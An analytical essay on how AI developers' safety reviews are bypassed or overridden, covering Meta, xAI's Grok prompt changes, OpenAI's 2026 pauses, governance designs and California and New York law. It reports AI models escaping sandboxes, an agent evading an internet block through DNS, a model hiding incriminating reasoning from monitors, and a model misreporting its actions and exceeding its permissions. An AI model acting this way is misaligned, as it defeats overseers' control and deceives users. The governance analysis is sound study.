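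Court documents describe a more direct override at Meta. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit. According to the filing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that these chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, could engage in sexual conversations. Meta said the state's selective choice of documents gave an inaccurate picture. As with OpenAI, the published evidence comes from a court opponent who wants to make the company look bad.

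### Changes to Grok that nobody reviewed

The two public cases that most clearly involve ordinary employees happened at xAI. Both concerned the *system prompt* of its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question. Changing a system prompt takes a few minutes and can alter millions of answers, so a company has good reason to have someone check each change.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found one telling it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. The company reversed the change.

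On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, bypassing its review process for such changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

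In the February case, the employee apparently meant well and did not think to ask. xAI did not say who made the May change or why. In neither statement did xAI mention an earlier refusal, a slow reviewer or a dispute with a safety team. Outsiders cannot check either account, and xAI had a reason to blame an unnamed individual for answers that matched its owner's political interests.

If the statements are accurate, the obvious remedy is a technical control. Google's production systems typically block sensitive programs from running unless someone has reviewed the code, and xAI could apply the same rule to system prompts. This would stop unreviewed changes by both careless and hostile employees.

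### Who bypassed what

Sorting the cases by who made the decision shows how few of them involve engineers:

| Case | Who acted | What kind of case it was | Had anyone objected beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | Bypass by a partner | OpenAI reportedly advised against it |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements, 2022 | Altman, by Toner's account | False or mistaken report of approval; unclear whether anything skipped review | None reported |
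| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Microsoft | Partner overrode advice | OpenAI reportedly gave warnings |
| Bard, 2023 | Head of the review team and senior leaders | Override by executives | Two reviewers recommended against launch |
| Model that Murati sent for review, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman, by Murati's account | Attempted bypass by an executive, which failed | None reported |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | Change of the process: less time for testing | Some staff felt rushed |
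| Meta's AI companions, 2024 | Zuckerberg, according to court filings | Override by an executive | Safety staff gave warnings |
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | One employee | Evasion by an employee | None reported |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's managers | Override of informal doubts | Some testers were uneasy |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Someone xAI did not name | Evasion, probably by an employee | None reported |
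| Meta's risk reviews, 2025 | Meta's management | Change of the process: AI replaces most reviewers | Former staff criticised the plan |

In five of these cases, somebody warned against a particular release beforehand, and an executive, a manager or a partner company received the warning and went ahead. They did not need to hide the release from the people who had objected, because those people could not stop it.

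None of the eleven cases shows that refusals drive engineers away from safety teams. To show this, a safety team would have to refuse a request, and the employee who made it, or a colleague who heard about it, would then have to keep a later project from the team. Employees at xAI skipped a review without any reported refusal, and although reviewers at Google objected, there is no report that product teams avoided them afterwards.

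The record suggests that a more helpful safety team would have made little difference in several cases. Google's reviewers could have been on excellent terms with the Bard team and still have had their advice rewritten. OpenAI's testers might have persuaded more people with a measurement of sycophancy than with an impression, but that would have required better tests more than friendlier relations. According to Murati, Altman was already trying to avoid a review when the board had not yet said anything about the model.

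Fear of a refusal could still have played a part in that last case. An executive might say that a model needs no review because he expects the board to object or take too long. Murati gives no motive in her published testimony, and Altman has not described one. Fear of a refusal could also have played a part in Microsoft's case in India, where OpenAI's advice may have persuaded someone that the joint board would say no. Refusals might therefore encourage executives and partners to avoid review, even if there is no public example of engineers doing so.

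### Why quiet evasion seldom becomes public

When an executive overrides a safety team, the reviewers know about it. They probably have their recommendation in writing, and some of them will be angry enough to tell a journalist. Directors and lawyers may know too, and a court can order them all to testify. But an engineer who decides not to mention a feature may be the only person who knows that it needed a review, and she has strong reasons to keep quiet.

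This difference can make a common kind of bypass look rare. Suppose that over several years, employees at AI developers quietly evaded safety reviews 200 times and executives overrode them 10 times. If 1% of the evasions and half of the overrides became public, readers would learn of two evasions and five overrides. They would think overrides were more than twice as common as evasions, when evasions were 20 times as common.

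The absence of any known case that followed a refusal is also weak evidence. If 50 of those 200 evasions happened because a safety team had refused an earlier request, and each had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that none of the 50 did would be about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). The public record would then look much as it does now, as it would if refusals had never caused an evasion.

The cases at xAI became public because people could see from Grok's responses that it was behaving strangely, and in February they could read the instruction that caused it. The public would not notice an employee running an unapproved experiment on an internal computing cluster. Overrides that led to visible failures are overrepresented for the same reason. OpenAI published a detailed account of the April 2025 update after many people had complained about it, and would have had little reason to do so if the testers'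 doubts had proved unfounded. The public record therefore can't show how often ignoring a reviewer does no harm.

OpenAI also appears in the record more than its competitors partly because Musk's lawsuit against it produced sworn evidence from a former technology chief, former directors and a former safety researcher. Executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind haven't faced comparable questions at a trial, so the lack of such testimony doesn't show that those companies follow their procedures more faithfully.

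Companies control much of the remaining evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing several safety researchers, who said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that the firings show AI developers alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

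The dispute matters even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Safety researchers are the most likely to notice that a release never reached them for review, and they are also likely to be the first to hear from an engineer who regrets skipping one. If they believe they could be fired for speaking about such things, outsiders will hear of even fewer evasions, however many occur.

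## Releases that AI developers held back

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice, slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra, and abandoned the release of that model's successor. Reviewers had also warned about Google's Bard, but Google launched it anyway. The reason for the difference matters to anyone designing a safety team, because a team can rely on written rules that hold in ordinary times, but such rules may add little if objections succeed only after a public embarrassment.

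### The Hugging Face breach and the first pause

OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments within three weeks. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for these tests.

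OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the research workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

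Astra had played no part in the breach, but it soon caused a separate concern. On August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is at this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
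- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

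OpenAI imposed the controls because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, so the safety staff did not have to prove that the model was dangerous. OpenAI confirmed only on September 1 that Astra was above the threshold. By then, it had seen the model break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update in 2025 had no similar default toward caution to rely on.

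OpenAI built a similar default into its new monitoring system. When the system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Credit Suisse's risk staff had no such deadline when Archegos exceeded its limits.

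OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research.

### How Astra was released

OpenAI introduced new security requirements for its largest run, restarted it on August 28, and released Astra on September 3. The delay had given its staff time to improve the model's safeguards and the research environment. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

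OpenAI also designed a test based on the Hugging Face breach. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is reassuring about the particular failure that had embarrassed the company, though a developer that trains a model soon after an incident will naturally work hardest on preventing a repeat.

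OpenAI released Astra even though it also found that the model was harder to monitor than Sol, because Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company called this decline in monitorability serious and said that improving monitoring remained a research priority. It also said that the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

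The Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for how easily people can monitor a model. OpenAI may have had good reasons to release Astra despite the decline in monitorability, since it also behaved better than Sol in most tests. But the company had delayed the release over a danger that did have a written threshold.

### A second pause and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, an AI agent searching for information inside a training sandbox got around the block on internet access, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The agent first used its built-in search tool, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. Finally, it contacted a public chatbot outside the company by exploiting weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.

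OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company paused training, evaluation and any tool use for its newest models. It decided never to restart the run in which the escape happened, even though that run already penalised such behaviour. The pause did not affect ChatGPT or other public products.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the pause was the company's second in three months. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 23, when OpenAI said it had tightened security and barred internet access.

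During the pause, OpenAI also gave up a launch. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, for The Wall Street Journal. The new model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Jain said it had become worse in two ways:

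- It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done.
- It was worse at "scope authorization". It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a remark also quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. News reports disagree about how final the decision was. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI told Zeff that it would concentrate on making future models safer instead, which supports Ray's account.

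None of these reports names the person who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but the company's leadership has the final say. The published accounts also omit how much worse the model scored and what threshold it had to meet. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing the two models on the same tests of deception and scope would help show whether the company fixed these faults or came to accept them.

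Unlike the people who doubted the GPT-4o update, the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra could point to tests on which the model did worse than one already in use. The decision to hold back the release is consistent with OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to let such problems block a launch.

### Why the objections succeeded

OpenAI also changed its plans in March 2026, when it shelved "adult mode", a proposed setting for erotic conversations with ChatGPT, after its advisers had objected. Comparing this with the later decisions shows how much the reasons varied:

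| What OpenAI did in 2026 | What came before it | Did a written threshold apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Shelved "adult mode" in March | Objections from advisers | No, the Preparedness Framework does not cover this kind of harm |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach | Not clearly |
| Slowed its work on Astra in August | Tests that could not rule out Critical capability | Yes |
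| Paused training in September | An agent's escape from a sandbox | None reported |
| Dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Worse results on deception and scope | OpenAI referred to a "bar" but gave no figure |

A written threshold clearly applied to only one of the five decisions, so it was evidently not necessary for holding back a release. It did speed up that one decision. OpenAI announced new restrictions on Astra a day after reaching its conclusion, and nobody had to argue from scratch about what a Critical model would require. OpenAI had published the framework in December 2023, long before it had such a model to sell, and an expensive rule is easier to agree to before anyone knows which launch it will delay.

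The Hugging Face breach may have mattered more than the rule. It had already led OpenAI to pause training before the company reached its conclusion about Astra, and it made a serious accident much easier to imagine. If the rule worked only because of the breach, OpenAI might ignore a future warning in a year without one. Some evidence against this comes from June 2025, when OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High threshold for biology, without a comparable accident. But OpenAI does not say those steps delayed a release, so they were a less demanding test of the rule.

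OpenAI's leaders also agreed with the safety staff, at least in public. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 chief executive Sam Altman had raised the idea, at a staff meeting, of a voluntary pause with rival companies. Former researchers had issued widely read warnings, and some employees had resigned. It would have been awkward for Altman to call for caution and then overrule his own researchers a few weeks later.

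None of these accounts shows a safety team stopping a release that executives still wanted after hearing the objection. OpenAI's advisory group has no veto over such a release. The events of 2026 therefore show that safety concerns can persuade OpenAI's leaders, but not what would have happened if they had not been persuaded.

### Commercial explanations

Outsiders find it hard to tell a safety pause from a commercial decision. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) described online commenters who suspected that OpenAI's August pause was marketing. Others wondered whether laboratories would start using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Commenters also asked what evidence outsiders could examine to check that the company's new protections worked.

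OpenAI had financial reasons to keep launching products. Its revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic, and a pause that delayed products would have displeased them.

However, the August pause cost OpenAI little in immediate sales. Altman said that the company still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that when OpenAI cancelled the model, customers already had GPT-6 Astra and the company had launched new Sol and Luna models the week before. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and demand for Astra was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers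 to its $200-a-month plan. It could not serve all the customers it already had, so it lost less by postponing a model that would attract more.

OpenAI may also have benefited politically from holding back the model. It confirmed the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time when their companies faced pressure over safety.

Even without any of this, GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have been bad for business. A customer who asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking will be angry if it falsely claims to have done so. AI ethics staff have more success when they can present a harm as a product fault, and deceiving the user is clearly one. The researchers might have found it harder to stop the release of a model that was honest with its users but more useful to criminals.

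Because OpenAI also had commercial reasons for these decisions, they are weaker evidence of what the company would do when safety is more expensive, though its safety concerns may still have been sincere. A better test would be a model that customers want and see no obvious faults in, and that crosses a threshold shortly before a competitor's launch.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

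The argument for such a change is that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the most capable models will come from companies with weaker safeguards. The careful developer will also have less influence over regulation and less access to the models that safety researchers need to study. On this view, a promise to pause alone could force a company to do something it thinks is harmful.

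One reply is that every developer can make this argument about the others. If they all do, none will pause, even if each would prefer that everyone did. A promise is also most useful when it is hard to keep, and competition makes a promise to pause hard to keep, so a developer that will pause only if its rivals do has given up the promise in the situation where it was most likely to matter.

The change also affects what a safety officer has to prove. Under a firm commitment, she only needs to show that the safeguards are inadequate. Without one, she may also have to convince the chief executive that a pause is worthwhile even if competitors continue, which depends on guesses about their plans. Anthropic's current policy limits this kind of reasoning by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any case that relies heavily on "marginal risk".

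Anthropic still suspended some work after it dropped the commitment. In July and August 2026 it examined more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which Claude models escaped from a sandbox. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the configuration of some training environments, and paused non-essential training.

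A company can therefore pause without having promised to. But Anthropic decided for itself which training was essential, and outsiders could not have used the policy to say that it had stopped too little. OpenAI's pauses, two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, total less than a month, which is too short to show whether a developer would accept falling far behind.

### Restricted access

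A safety team can sometimes limit a release rather than approve or refuse it outright. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Mythos Preview model. OpenAI released Astra to the general public, but initially let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It planned to extend these to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, so that they could find flaws before attackers did and repair them.

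Limiting a release to a few customers could reduce the temptation to avoid safety review. A product manager who expects either full approval or a refusal has a strong reason to hide a doubtful feature. If she expects permission to launch to 50 customers next week, she loses less by asking. The safety team also learns how people use the model before millions have it, and can withdraw it more easily if something goes wrong.

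Limiting access to a model offers less protection as the group with access grows. Suppose each organisation has an independent 0.1% chance of misusing the model or letting an attacker in. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one will do so is about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). With 500, it is about 39%. If the safety team reviews only the first launch, a commercial team could go from 50 organisations to 500 through a series of small expansions, none of which looks important. Treating each large expansion as a new release would prevent this but would require more reviews.

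OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity plan in April 2026 that advanced abilities were unlikely to stay within a few leading American laboratories for long. Restricting one model therefore gives defenders a temporary head start, which helps only if they quickly repair the flaws the model finds.

Restricting which customers can use a model also does not reduce the danger it poses inside the company. The breach of Hugging Face and the escape in September both happened during testing or training, before any customers had access. Internal danger is also the main worry of staff who believe that their companies' strongest internal models cannot be controlled. Limiting access would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra more honest, which may be why OpenAI held it back completely instead of offering it to a few testers.

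### Did staff try to avoid the new controls?

No public account shows whether OpenAI employees complied with the controls that the company introduced in 2026 or tried to get around them. The company has published figures on what the controls cost and how its models behaved under them, but not on how its researchers responded.

OpenAI has tested whether its models try to bypass a refusal. It put them in simulated office work just after an automatic reviewer had refused an action. A model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it tried a similar command or exploited a badly configured system to avoid the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent result for OpenAI's staff.

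Research on office workers gives some reason to expect workarounds. The new controls blocked or delayed people's main work, sometimes for weeks, and AI researchers have the skills to find another way to run an experiment. But OpenAI quickly gave researchers a limited but approved way to run code, and isolated its networks so that ignoring an instruction would not be enough to get around the rules. Many researchers probably also thought the controls were justified after a breach that had made international news.

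The most likely evasion would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. OpenAI's August rules require the new monitoring for training and evaluation with tools if a model is at least as capable as Sol. A researcher whose experiment is waiting for approval could switch to a weaker model, which the rule encourages. She could also be too lenient and classify a model that meets the threshold as just below it. An auditor could check whether unusually many models were rated just below the threshold after August, as Berg and colleagues did with the loan officers' first entries, and then test a sample of them.

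## How coverage, detection and authority combine

A safety team with the power to refuse releases may see fewer of them than a team that only advises. To judge whether the power is worth the loss, a company can multiply three numbers:

chance of stopping a dangerous release = coverage × detection × authority

Detection counts only the dangerous releases that reach reviewers, and authority only those that reviewers recognise.

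### Comparing three designs

Nobody has measured all three numbers at an AI developer, so the figures in this table are invented.

| Design | Coverage | Detection | Authority | Dangerous releases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate that people avoid | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 43% |
| Helper without a veto | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 27% |
| Split design: one person advises, another decides | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 61% |

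The strict team stops many more dangerous releases than the helper does, even though it never sees 40% of them, because the company acts on only 40% of the helper's warnings. The helper would do better only if the strict team's coverage fell below about 0.37 (0.266 ÷ 0.72), meaning that staff kept more than six in ten dangerous releases away from it. Avoidance on that scale is far from inevitable. At the bank where Berg studied mortgages, most of the loans that should have gone to a risk manager did.

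The helper could also stop as many dangerous releases as the strict team if she persuaded executives to follow 65% of her warnings. Becoming even more popular with product teams would help little, since perfect coverage would raise the share she stops only from 27% to 28%.

The split design does best in the table only because of the assumption that people can't easily avoid it. If its coverage were 0.6, the same as the strict team's, it would stop 38% of dangerous releases. It needs coverage of about 0.68 to stop as many as the strict team does.

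Multiplying average coverage by average detection can mislead if staff withhold some kinds of dangerous release more than others. Suppose half of a company's dangerous releases have obvious faults, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and half have subtle ones, which they catch 45% of the time. Average detection is 70%. Managers submit 80% of the subtle cases but only 40% of the obvious ones, because they expect the team to refuse those. Average coverage is therefore 60%. Multiplying the averages gives 42%, but reviewers will recognise only 37% of all dangerous releases.

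A single cause can also lower coverage, detection and authority at once. Each might normally be 0.9, and the company would stop about 73% of dangerous releases. If a rushed launch cut each to 0.5, the company would stop only about 13%. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters such as the Challenger explosion, and warn that organisations get a false sense of control when they multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components.

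### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out dangers that people remove before review. A strict team may deter people from submitting dangerous features, as Berg thinks risk managers deterred weak loan applications. A helper may get more dangers fixed during design. If the strict team deterred 20 of 100 dangers before review and the helper got 40 fixed, the strict team would prevent about 55 in total and the helper about 56, although the helper did much worse in the table.

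It also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a company makes 1,000 releases, 20 of them dangerous, and the strict team sees 600, including 12 of the dangerous ones. If the team objects to 80% of the dangerous releases it sees and mistakenly to 10% of the harmless ones, it will make about 10 justified objections and 59 mistaken ones. Product managers will notice that most of the team's objections are mistaken, and executives may start to overrule it.

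Reviews delay releases even when they end in approval. If each of 600 releases waits three days for review, the delays total 1,800 days, and some of those releases will be repairs that make a product safer.

Finally, refusals can reduce future coverage. If the strict team started with coverage of 0.95 and lost 10% of that coverage each year as stories about refusals spread, its coverage would fall below 0.37 after nine years. If it lost 30% a year, that would take three years. No study gives the real rate, which is a serious gap because the rate determines how long a strict team stays ahead of a helper.

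### Making review hard to avoid

A company can raise coverage by requiring review of certain releases, such as any that let an agent spend customers' money. These triggers work best when the company's systems can check them automatically. Software can check whether an agent has permission to make purchases, but a trigger such as "a significant change" leaves a manager plenty of room for interpretation. She could still split one large change into five small ones, so the system should compare each version with the last one reviewers approved.

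The deployment system can also block anything that lacks a record of approval, as Google's does with unreviewed code for sensitive programs. But this can't stop a partner that has its own copy of a model.

A review just before release comes too late for some dangers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A company could therefore also require review before a large training run or before staff use a new model internally.

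Each extra trigger for review sends reviewers more harmless work. Unless the company hires more reviewers, they will have less time for each case and will detect a smaller share of the problems in the work they see, which will offset some of the gain in coverage.

### Giving testers enough time

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model, with limits on how much they could use it.

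If each day of testing had an independent 10% chance of revealing a danger, testers would find it 41% of the time in five days and 88% of the time in 20. With the split design's other figures, the company would stop 33% of dangerous releases after five days of testing and 71% after 20. Real tests overlap, so the later days would probably add less than this.

Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished flaws. He told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone runs it.

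Outside testers may lack independence as well as time. Companies give them access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. A tester who fears losing access has a motive to soften a report, as does a risk officer who fears dismissal. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

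NASA has a stricter standard for software that could endanger astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how a separate team with its own managers and budget checks this software. They propose that AI developers pay into a shared fund for evaluators, so that no company pays the people who examine its models.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and OpenAI promised the same. This access should help with detection if the companies provide it, but it wouldn't let the evaluators stop anything.

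### Separating advice from decisions

Banks often divide responsibility for risk into *three lines of defence*, and the researcher Jonas Schuett has proposed that AI developers do the same. The first line is the teams that do the work and manage its everyday risks. Specialists in the second line advise these teams and challenge their judgements. The third line is *internal audit*, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board.

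The model does not determine who can refuse a release, so a company has to decide that separately. A safety engineer could join the shopping-agent team in its first week and help fix problems, without any power over the launch. A reviewer who has not worked with the team would then examine the finished agent and decide whether to release it. The team could discuss a doubtful design with someone who will not be judging it, and the reviewer would have no friendships with the team to protect.

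The company has to decide in advance what the adviser must tell the reviewer. Engineers may stop confiding in her if she passes on everything, but if she passes on nothing, the reviewer may miss a danger she knows about, as happened at Credit Suisse when the team closest to the client kept the $3 billion calculation to itself. One possible rule is that the adviser must report severe dangers immediately, and other problems only if the engineers haven't fixed them before launch.

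Separation alone did not save Credit Suisse, so the person who decides whether to launch also needs protection from the people who want to launch. Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a share in the final decision, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first or second line of defense. An officer who both makes decisions and checks them may find it awkward to report their own mistakes.

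Naming one decision-maker prevents a committee from approving something without anyone taking responsibility. But a decision-maker who expects blame for every accident and no credit for useful products may refuse too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare her to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge her on whether she disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, even if the decision turned out badly.

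Junior staff who object need protection too. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest keeping their names out of the public record, and cite Toyota's rule that any worker can stop the production line without punishment. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI developers, only a few had written down comparable protections. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% for letting staff speak up, while eight others scored 10% or less.

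Objections also have to reach people who can act on them. OpenAI scored 90% for oversight by its board, which can reverse executives' decisions, but nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Even a powerful board can do little if it hears about reviews only from the chief executive, so the head of the safety team should be able to report to it directly.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues that auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Auditors could also look for evasion by comparing launches with reviews, and check whether the adviser's warnings reached the person who decided. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest score for internal audit, but it was only 50% because the company's framework mentions an independent audit and doesn't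 make clear whether the auditors examine AI risks themselves. OpenAI and Meta scored zero.

Internal auditors usually work after the event and cannot refuse a release. They affect coverage mainly by making people more likely to get caught. Research on security policies links a higher chance of getting caught to better compliance. Schuett acknowledges that auditing slows work down and that senior managers can capture the auditors. Auditors may also fail to recognise a bad practice.

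### A supervisor who can stop a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give control of AI away one delegation at a time, until nobody can refuse. They want every developer to say publicly who inside the company can stop a model, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer must include a name, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never used or tested such a power should say so.

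They propose three measures, which affect different parts of the formula:

- A record of each important decision, written before anyone acts on it. It names the person responsible and shows who objected and how the company responded. This would mostly strengthen authority, by making it harder to ignore a warning quietly.
- An independent supervisor inside each company who does not report to the chief executive. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, such as a very large training run or the release of a model above a stated capability level.
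- Two published figures, showing how long a model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. The company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step. This would protect detection from being squeezed by deadlines.

Only the supervisor would have a new power to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything. They accept that if only one company submitted to a supervisor, it could lose ground to its rivals, so they would bring the power into force only once a set number of companies had signed up. For now, they ask companies only to publish who holds which powers. Publishing this could embarrass a company where nobody can overrule the chief executive, but it would not change who decides.

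The two figures are a warning sign but don't measure safety, since a slow review can still be a bad one. Delays in understanding a problem still matter. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

Little direct evidence supports the proposal. Its appendix lists 50 older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, but the researchers chose the examples themselves and call them "principles, not proof". Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. The researchers concede that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract, and that those with the power to act may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest ones before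 the bank collapsed in 2023.

A decision record has the same weakness as a release review, because someone has to recognise that a decision is important enough to record. A manager who thinks her feature is too minor for a safety review will probably think it too minor to record. The proposal would therefore do more about executives who override objections than about employees who never ask for a review.

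A supervisor would also need thresholds that the company could not change. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should set these with help from governments, academics and civil society groups, rather than alone. It points out that food and drug companies do not have the final say on whether their own products are safe.

### What the law requires

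California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about as much as OpenAI earned every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

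Although the law gives officials no power to refuse a release, it can turn a company's own rules into legal duties. If a company's framework says that no model may launch without the safety team's approval, an executive who launches one anyway exposes the company to a fine. If the framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive, as OpenAI's does, the chief executive can overrule the safety team without breaking the law. Companies therefore have a reason to promise their safety teams less authority. The law limits this a little by requiring companies to publish and justify any important change to the framework within 30 days.

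SB 53 does more for employees who object. It bans retaliation against staff who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously and give them monthly updates. Directors and officers must see the reports at least once a quarter, except for any that accuse them personally. SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists. An engineer on a product team who regrets skipping a review would generally have to rely on California's broader whistleblower law.

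New York came closer to creating a power to refuse releases. An earlier version of its RAISE Act, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), would have banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

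The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits the ban and the provision for court orders and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Neither law counts a skipped review alone as a critical safety incident. New York's text has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections.

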